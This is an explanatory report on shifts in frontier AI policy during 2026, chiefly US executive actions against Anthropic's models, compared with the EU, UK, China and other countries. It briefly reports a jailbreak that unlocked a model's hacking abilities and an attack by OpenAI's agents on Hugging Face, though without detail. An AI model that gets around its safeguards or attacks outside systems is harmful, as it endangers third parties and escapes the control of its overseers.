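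Trump could easily undo Biden's policy because it was made by executive order, though this does not explain why he wanted to. Biden had little alternative, since Republicans controlled the House and Congress had not agreed on any law for frontier models. A statute would have been harder to undo, but Trump might still have declined to enforce it, as his officials did with the Diffusion Rule. The 2022 chip controls were not in a statute either, but most of them survived because both parties supported them.

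The three bills on chips would limit what a president can do alone. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block licences for chip sales to countries such as China. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that such laws would stop future presidents from using export controls to bargain. Trump could veto the defence bill that contains them, as he vetoed an earlier defence bill in December 2020. Congress overrode that veto, and the earlier bill's section on AI, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, is still law.

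## Why did the Trump administration change course again in 2026?

At the start of 2026, the federal government still had almost no safety requirements for frontier developers. In April, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Over the next three months, the White House planned a review of new models, dropped the plan, revived it with a shorter review period, and then restricted two models that Anthropic had already released.

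### An order cancelled and revived

By early May journalists were reporting that the White House wanted a way to check frontier models before release. Goldman (2026) describes one idea, a working group of officials and companies, in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Kevin Hassett, who directs the president's National Economic Council, went further on 6 May, telling Fox Business that companies should release future models only after a process had proven them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a medicine, so Hassett was describing something close to licensing.

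The safety institute would have struggled to run such a system. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, but in January Congress had given it at most $10 million to expand, and a conservative think tank considered it underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts. It had also just changed leaders. The administration dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, days after he started as director, and unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had told them about his appointment.

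The drafted order was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. Developers could choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the leaders of five companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that officials blamed David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser but telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice.

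Trump signed a similar order twelve days later, on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The signed order cut the maximum access period from 90 days to 30, although some industry officials had wanted 14. It also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

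The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the system. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let officials use such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which would get it early so that they could repair their systems. The order also told agencies to strengthen their own computer security and told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

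### How does the June order compare with Biden's?

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty on developers** | Report to the government | None |
| **Models covered** | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Those above a classified level of hacking ability |
| **Dangers covered** | Several, including biological weapons and cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
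| **What officials receive** | Training plans, security measures and test results | Early use of the model, if the developer agrees |
| **Agencies in charge** | Mainly Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, consulting Commerce and others |
| **Legal basis for the duty** | Defense Production Act | No duty, so none needed |
| **Permission to release a model** | Not required | Not required, and the order rules out using it to create such a requirement |

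In early May, Goldman expected the administration to adopt many of Biden's policies, but the June order left out the only part of Biden's order that was binding on frontier developers. It built on the voluntary testing that had continued under both presidents. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, is right that the stance shifted, since Trump officials had mocked this kind of review a year earlier. But developers had the same legal duties on 3 June as on 1 June, so the order was not a reversal in that sense.

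Unlike a compute threshold, the new way of choosing models directly measures something a model can do. But a developer could calculate for itself whether it had crossed Biden's threshold. Now it has to ask the government, and outsiders can't check the answer. A test of hacking ability would also miss a model that was bad at hacking but good at helping somebody make a biological virus.

In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray says it thinks the order will matter more than its voluntary form suggests, because the classified tests and the review period are substantial new procedures. If a later president wanted to make testing compulsory, officials would already know how to do it, but the president would need legal authority that this order does not provide.

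### The 18-day restriction on Anthropic

In his next measure, a national security directive of 5 June, Trump instructed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. Some policy experts linked the directive to Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court.

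On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was public and had extra safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

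Three days later the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require licences when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

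Lawyers doubted that these powers extended this far. Customers use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving a copy, and Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have it. The second regulation names particular countries, but the letter applied to all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. On 18 June, members of Congress questioned the new use of export controls in a letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

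The government and Anthropic also disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), however, says the company tested several older and weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The government published no evidence that would settle the disagreement.

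On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Four days later Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurements, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

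### From "hoax" to accord

The administration kept trying to remove other rules. On 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act, Broadband Breakfast reports.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July did not lead to a new federal duty on developers either. In mid-September, when Amodei and Altman were calling for a slower pace, Trump telephoned a technology summit in Los Angeles and dismissed the warnings. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, he told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax" but conceded that "we have to be careful".

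About two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* says the one-page accord commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal checks, outside audits and reviews by company boards. The companies also agreed to work to keep their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the promises "morally binding".

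On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders come from the FTC, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The Force had 120 days to study the risks and existing law and recommend a response. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it commissioned studies of cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton had already rejected a pause in development, arguing that consumer-protection and product-liability law could deal with harms from AI (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

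The Force soon changed its approach. In October it warned developers to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. On 12 November, nine days after the midterm elections, its officials instead urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for such incidents for a year, to encourage reporting. An unnamed official gave this account to Bloomberg, and Shorouk News relayed it in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Protection may well produce more reports than threats, but companies had about a month to respond to the threats before the Force changed course.

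The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review, a 13 October memo assigned it to coordinate the department's AI investigations and lawsuits, including lawsuits over AI policy, and to write guidance on prosecutions. It can ask the department's offices to notify it before they open cases or bring charges, but it does not seem to have the power to stop them.

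At a meeting with the Force on 3 December, the six companies accepted dates for internal controls, outside audits and board reviews. By 31 December each company was to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and announce how it would check that its models do not enter other computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 each was to have minimum standards for these internal controls, according to CNA.

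### Who could enforce these measures?

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Who had to do what | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on advanced AI | Agencies had to build a voluntary testing system | The president, over his own agencies |
| 5 June | National security directive | Agencies had to end certain AI contracts | The president, over his own agencies |
| 12 June | Commerce letter, lifted 30 June | Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals access | Commerce and federal prosecutors |
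| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies promised controls and audits | Nobody directly |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Officials had to study risks and make recommendations | The president |
| 13 October, announced 5 November | Justice Department task force | The department's offices had to report AI cases on request | The attorney general |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | The same six companies promised to meet dates | Nobody directly |

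Only the June letter placed a legal duty on a frontier developer. The other measures bound officials or relied on companies to keep their word. But after June, a request from the administration for voluntary cooperation could carry a threat. When OpenAI agreed to a limited release, its competitor was still under export controls, and OpenAI knew that Commerce could send it a similar letter.

Existing consumer law offers another route. Days after the accord, the FTC took steps toward legal action against AI companies over the safety of their products. The FTC can also sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might sue a signatory that falsely advertised an outside audit. A company that openly missed its deadline would be harder to sue.

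### Why did the policy keep changing?

In the spring, the administration said it was responding to new evidence. Hassett described Mythos as the first of many models that could create vulnerabilities, and the June order covers only the danger that Mythos had revealed. The accord's promise about unintended hacking similarly followed the Hugging Face attack. But new evidence can't explain the cancellation on 21 May, since nobody has pointed to anything reassuring that officials learned that week. That explanation also fits badly with Trump's "hoax" remarks, which came after the attack. In June the Amazon report was new evidence, but the government had tested Fable 5 only days earlier and already knew that safeguards could fail.

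The administration may also have changed course because security agencies gained influence. The June order gives the NSA's director the final decision on which models it covers, and Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. An intelligence chief now leads the Force, with a Pentagon official as vice-chairman. These agencies also had their own reasons to want early access. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But the draft order that Trump refused to sign in May already gave the NSA a leading role. The officials who wanted that draft signed reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not run a security agency.

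Sacks's departure helps explain why plans for vetting could develop in the spring, and his telephone call helps explain why the signing fell through. The dates fit this account well, but the evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom had just lost an argument to him. One source gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump signed most of the same text within two weeks, so the call seems to have delayed and perhaps weakened the order.

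The dispute with Anthropic is the most plausible explanation for the form of the June directive. Officials used a power they had never used before against a company they were already fighting in court, a week after another directive that seemed aimed at the company. If Anthropic is right that rival models could do the same things, officials had no technical reason to single it out. Yet the complaint came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and had little reason to damage it. The government also pressured OpenAI that month, though with a request rather than an order. And if officials had wanted an excuse to block Fable 5, they could have objected before its release instead of approving it.

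Electoral pressure explains Trump's decisions in the autumn better than those in the spring. That spring, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of Trump's movement asked him to require testing of advanced models. Days later, he cancelled the signing of even a voluntary scheme. By September, 57 percent of Americans said Trump had handled AI poorly, while 23 percent said he had handled it well, according to a University of Massachusetts poll cited by IBTimes UK. He signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, and Bloomberg linked the creation of the Force to public concern that the administration could no longer ignore. The new name for AI was also partly an attempt to improve the technology's image, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

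Winning votes does not seem to have been the administration's only motive. After the election on 3 November it softened its line on liability, but it also set the accord's first deadlines in December. By then it faced pressure from Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats had won majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January, the new majorities would be able to summon officials and executives to explain what the accord had achieved.

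These explanations are compatible but hard to rank. Mythos probably put vetting on the agenda, and because there was no settled procedure, a single phone call was enough to take it off again. The June directive is the weakest part of the record, because the letter did not give Anthropic specific details of the security concern. Officials' emails or testimony, which the new Congress might obtain, could show whether they had compared Fable 5 with other models before they acted.

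### What did the changes cost?

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the June reversals harmed allies and investors. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the export directive withdrew it days later. Security staff in other countries also lost a tool for finding flaws in their systems. Two of the largest AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company is harder to value if the government can suspend its main product in an afternoon. The concern is reasonable, but Chatham House gives no figures for the damage to investors.

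Chatham House's other objections are to the restrictions themselves, and would apply even if the policy were steady. It doubts that the restrictions can stop powerful models from spreading, and points out that restricting a model just before release does nothing to slow the development of the next one. It also argues that keeping foreign safety institutes away from American models leaves everyone with less evidence about shared risks.

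Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, objected mainly to the lack of a process. Writing on 26 May, after the cancelled signing, they accepted that the draft order had real drawbacks. A company that took part might release its models later than one that did not, and officials could favour some companies when choosing trusted partners. But they argued that without an agreed procedure, the government would obtain access through private deals, then overreach when a dangerous model appeared. They wanted Congress to provide stability.

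The directive against Anthropic came 17 days later and looks very much like what they had predicted. It also shows a limit to their argument, because Trump had by then signed an order establishing a procedure, and officials bypassed it. The 60 days for setting up the system had barely begun, so this was not a fair test of the system. Still, a voluntary order can't stop the commerce secretary from using a different power whenever he thinks a threat is urgent.

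In defence of the administration, it corrected itself in 18 days, whereas the Diffusion Rule stayed on the books unenforced for 18 months. Once officials discover that a restriction is unnecessary, keeping it for the sake of consistency does more harm than dropping it. Lutnick presented the June restriction as useful, writing that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). By the end, Anthropic had a better filter and the government had promises it could use with later models.

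This defence is persuasive if officials changed their minds because they had learned something, but much weaker if they could have learned it by asking Anthropic a few questions before sending the letter. It also covers only the lifting of the restriction, and does little to justify cancelling the May order and then signing most of it. Mayer Brown suggests a way to reduce the uncertainty while still letting officials act fast. Once Commerce knows which technical abilities worry it, it could publish them in a temporary category of controlled items that export law already provides. Officials could still change the list quickly, but developers would know before releasing a model whether it was likely to cause trouble.

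## Have other governments held a steadier course?

The European Union has kept its duties on developers of general-purpose models in force since August 2025. Since then, the American government has imposed one duty on a frontier developer and lifted it 18 days later. Britain has promised a law on frontier models since 2024 but has not published a draft. China has issued a series of narrow binding rules and shelved a general law. Several other governments also changed course, but mostly by dropping proposals before they became law, which attracts less attention than repealing a law.

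### The European Union

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. A model that can write essays, code and legal letters has no single use, so it fitted this scheme badly. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the Parliament's online timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

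The chapter nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on these models and suggested codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American ones. Negotiators settled on binding duties a few weeks later. Every developer has to document its models and summarise its training data. Developers of the largest models, which the EU identifies mainly by a compute threshold, also have to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

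The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, with its duties taking effect in phases. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of these models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
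| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards that go with them were not finished. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first standard did not come out until October 2026. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

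When the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, a Commission spokesman said there would be none, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as insisting that this was "not about backing down from the rules". Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

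This was a delay and not a reversal, because the aim and the duties stayed the same. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt from the Act unless their developers later change the design significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. The delay therefore gave companies that sell hiring software to private employers another 16 months to launch products that the rules may never cover.

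Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the other side. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU merely bought itself time. The legislators set fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose in 2027 between another delay and enforcing rules that companies don't know how to meet.

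The Omnibus did not change the duties for frontier models, but it gave the Commission's AI Office more power. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the office now has sole responsibility for certain systems built on general-purpose models. It can open investigations, carry out inspections and impose repeated penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover. On 2 August 2026 the Commission also gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

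Models released before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that standards would. The Commission has kept to its schedule, but it has not yet faced the hardest test of that schedule, which would be imposing a large fine on an American company during a trade dispute.

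### Britain's unwritten bill

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in the UK published a white paper in March 2023 that left AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. That November it held the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and founded the first AI safety institute. The government later responded to comments on the white paper in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, where the minister responsible called the approach "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety". The approach included no new law.

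The UK's Labour Party pledged "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). After Labour won the election in July 2024, the King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". A draft was supposed to be ready by the end of that year, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, but none appeared.

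Early in 2025, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, then dropped the narrow bill, which would have required developers to submit their models for testing. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation* reports that he wanted a broader bill, also covering copyright, in the session starting in 2026. This tied the testing of frontier models to a bitter dispute between artists and technology companies. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

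Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters in August that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing no longer protected the public (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. It objected that no regulator can stop the release of a dangerous model, and that developers deal with the safety institute only voluntarily (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*).

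Narayan's answers varied. He told an audience at Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese cites, considers this an overstatement, because developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by the owners but are not forbidden to train. On 12 October Narayan promised that "we will legislate wherever necessary" and proposed changes to a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, replied that the announcement contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

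Burnham seems to have become alarmed in November, after a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet identified them. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his response. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget included another £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defences. He also wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial uses.

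Burnham hopes to reach an international agreement at a summit in November 2027, and he wants common international principles before a British bill. As of 2 December 2026, the government had no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

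Britain has not reversed its policy on frontier models, because it never imposed a duty it could withdraw. What it promises has changed much more than what it does. The institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, has tested models under three prime ministers from two parties. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that its annual budget is about eight times that of the American institute.

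But this practice depends on the consent of AI companies and the American government. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from accessing the newest models. By October the British institute was testing them again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law could require companies to provide access, at least if they wanted to sell in Britain, but it couldn't force the American government to allow it.

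### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 began a series of summits whose focus shifted from catastrophe to opportunity in just over two years. There, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to study the risks together but accepted no binding duties.

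At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders put safety alongside two other goals in a declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", and sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. Safety was one of seven qualities listed in the Paris statement, which said that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The statement gave more space to access to AI in poorer countries, jobs and energy use than to safety.

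Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" and said international rules should encourage AI "rather than strangle it". The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's statement, though about 60 other countries and organisations, including China, did.

The United States and Britain may have refused for different reasons. Vance objected to regulation. A British spokesman said that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, and he denied that Britain was following the Americans. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, treats Britain's refusal as part of a sharp turn away from safety and towards American priorities. She also reports that both countries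 proposed a new name for the international network of safety institutes, which the other members rejected. Yet Britain's work changed less than its language. It went on to help lead the network's next two joint tests, while the United States took part in neither.

The fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, took place in Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI, and its motto was a Sanskrit phrase meaning roughly "welfare for all, happiness for all". More than 80 countries signed, including the United States and Britain. The American delegation had little to object to, since the declaration was voluntary and contained little about restraint. The delegation's leader, Michael Kratsios, said in Delhi that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

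Each host chose the summit's title and wrote much of the text, so the series is partly a record of what Britain, South Korea, France and India wanted. The topics also did not match events, as delegates in Delhi discussed AI's benefits two months before Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos. Burnham's Manchester Compact would return to the subject of the Bletchley summit, but it would go through the G20, where Trump's government would also have to agree.

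### China: stability or discretion?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet, has regulated AI one application at a time:

- From March 2022, companies had to register influential recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in apps, and let users turn off personalised recommendations.
- From January 2023, they had to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video.
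- From August 2023, chatbots and similar services for the public had to follow rules on training data and content, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values".
- From September 2025, companies had to label AI-generated material more generally, both visibly and in the file's hidden data.

The 2023 rules work as a form of licensing. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service before offering it to the public. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company tests its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. By the end of 2024, officials had registered 302 services.

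The CAC changed course once while writing these rules. Its draft of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, and retrain a model within three months if it produced prohibited content. In July the CAC issued a much milder final version with six other government bodies, including the state planning agency, which is responsible for economic growth. This version asked companies to take effective measures to improve the data and exempted research not offered to the public. The change came before the rules took effect, so companies never had to comply with the stricter version.

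China's plans for a general AI law have been less steady. Its cabinet, the State Council, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025 and referred only to legislative work for the healthy development of AI. It gave no public explanation. One plausible reason is that officials did not want to write broad duties into law while Chinese companies were catching up with American ones. They may also have been satisfied with narrow rules, which a ministry can revise without the legislature's approval.

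China's written policy is stable. The aims of controlling public information and building a strong industry have not changed, and each rule has added to earlier ones without repealing them. But the written rules are a weaker guide than Europe's to how officials will treat a particular company. Officials can delay a registration without explaining why, and a company has little chance of overturning the decision in court. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes Chinese technology regulation as a cycle of leniency and sudden crackdowns, like the one on internet companies that began in late 2020. The rules changed little as that crackdown intensified.

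This makes China's record hard to compare with America's. When the US Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it had to tell exporters, and government auditors later ruled on what it had done. If Chinese officials stopped applying a rule, outsiders might never find out, so a count of announced reversals will be too low for China. China's binding rules also deal mainly with what a service tells the public. A company can train a frontier model there without showing that the model could not help someone attack a power grid, so China offers little evidence about how long strict duties on frontier development would last.

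### Two short reversals

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting so much personal information, and the lack of any check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on the 28th after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check.

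The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. With records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, they compared the change in Italians' output after the ban with the change among programmers in other European countries. The first version of their study, from 2023, covered more than 8,000 users. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many Italians probably regained access, since searches for ways around internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, software that hides a user's location.

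The results differed in a later version, which covered more than 36,000 users and included measures of quality. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first result therefore doesn't show that the ban simply halved productivity, even for two days. Neither version measured what Italians gained in privacy.

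India's reversal was faster. In February 2024 a minister complained that Google's Gemini had broken Indian law in its answer to whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March the technology ministry advised platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested. Within days the minister said the advisory was not meant for start-ups, and on 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that asked for warning labels and did not mention permission.

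Italy and India each reacted to a single company's product, and each withdrew its main demand within weeks. But the Italian authority told OpenAI exactly what it had to do and secured lasting changes. The US Commerce Department gave Anthropic no such exact instructions in June 2026. The Indian ministry had told companies to get permission but had not set up a procedure for granting it.

### South Korea, Canada and Australia

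| Country | Measure adopted or proposed | What changed | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** | AI Basic Act, with duties on high-impact uses and on the largest models | The law took effect on time, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year | Passed December 2024, in force 22 January 2026 | Companies needed time to prepare |
| **Canada** | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, with duties on high-impact systems | The bill died when the prime minister suspended Parliament, and the next government did not revive it | Proposed June 2022, died January 2025 | The new AI minister wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits |
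| **Australia** | Ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings | The government dropped them in favour of existing laws and a new safety institute | Proposed September 2024, dropped December 2025 | Existing laws were adaptable enough, and AI could raise productivity |

South Korea's legislature passed its AI law less than two weeks after impeaching the president, and a president from the opposing party put it into effect. Canada's bill lapsed when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament before resigning, and his successor's government could have reintroduced it but did not. Australia's Labor government dropped its own proposal after winning re-election with a larger majority, so a change of party or a hostile parliament can hardly explain the decision.

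### What explains the differences?

Parliamentary government does not make a country steadier. A prime minister with a secure majority can pass a law quickly and keep it, but can also abandon a plan without seeking approval. Labour has had a large majority in Britain since 2024 but has neither passed an AI law nor abandoned its plan for one. Canada and Australia, also parliamentary systems, dropped their plans, while South Korea, which elects a president, kept its law.

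Legislation better predicts which policies have lasted. The EU and South Korea both passed AI statutes and have so far kept the duties in them, though they have delayed some of the duties or the penalties for breaching them. Postponing part of the EU's AI Act took eight months and required a proposal from the Commission and agreement between the Parliament and the Council. But governments pass statutes when support is already broad, so that support may have done as much as the legal form to keep the policies in place. China has also kept its rules for years without a statute on AI.

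Another possibility is that governments find it easier to regulate foreign companies. France and Germany tried to weaken the rules on general-purpose models when each had a promising company of its own, and most of the companies now subject to the strictest European obligations are American. But Canada and Australia have no leading frontier developer, and they still gave up their plans. Small markets may fear that a company will withhold its products, as happened in Italy for a month, whereas few companies can afford to leave the EU.

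The United States has tried to get other governments to loosen their rules. Besides Vance's speech, Trump threatened in August 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Such pressure had already worked on technology policy in June 2025, when Canada cancelled a tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In the same week as the Paris summit, the Commission announced it was withdrawing a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. It said it saw no prospect of agreement, and Virkkunen denied that the EU was cutting rules because of American pressure.

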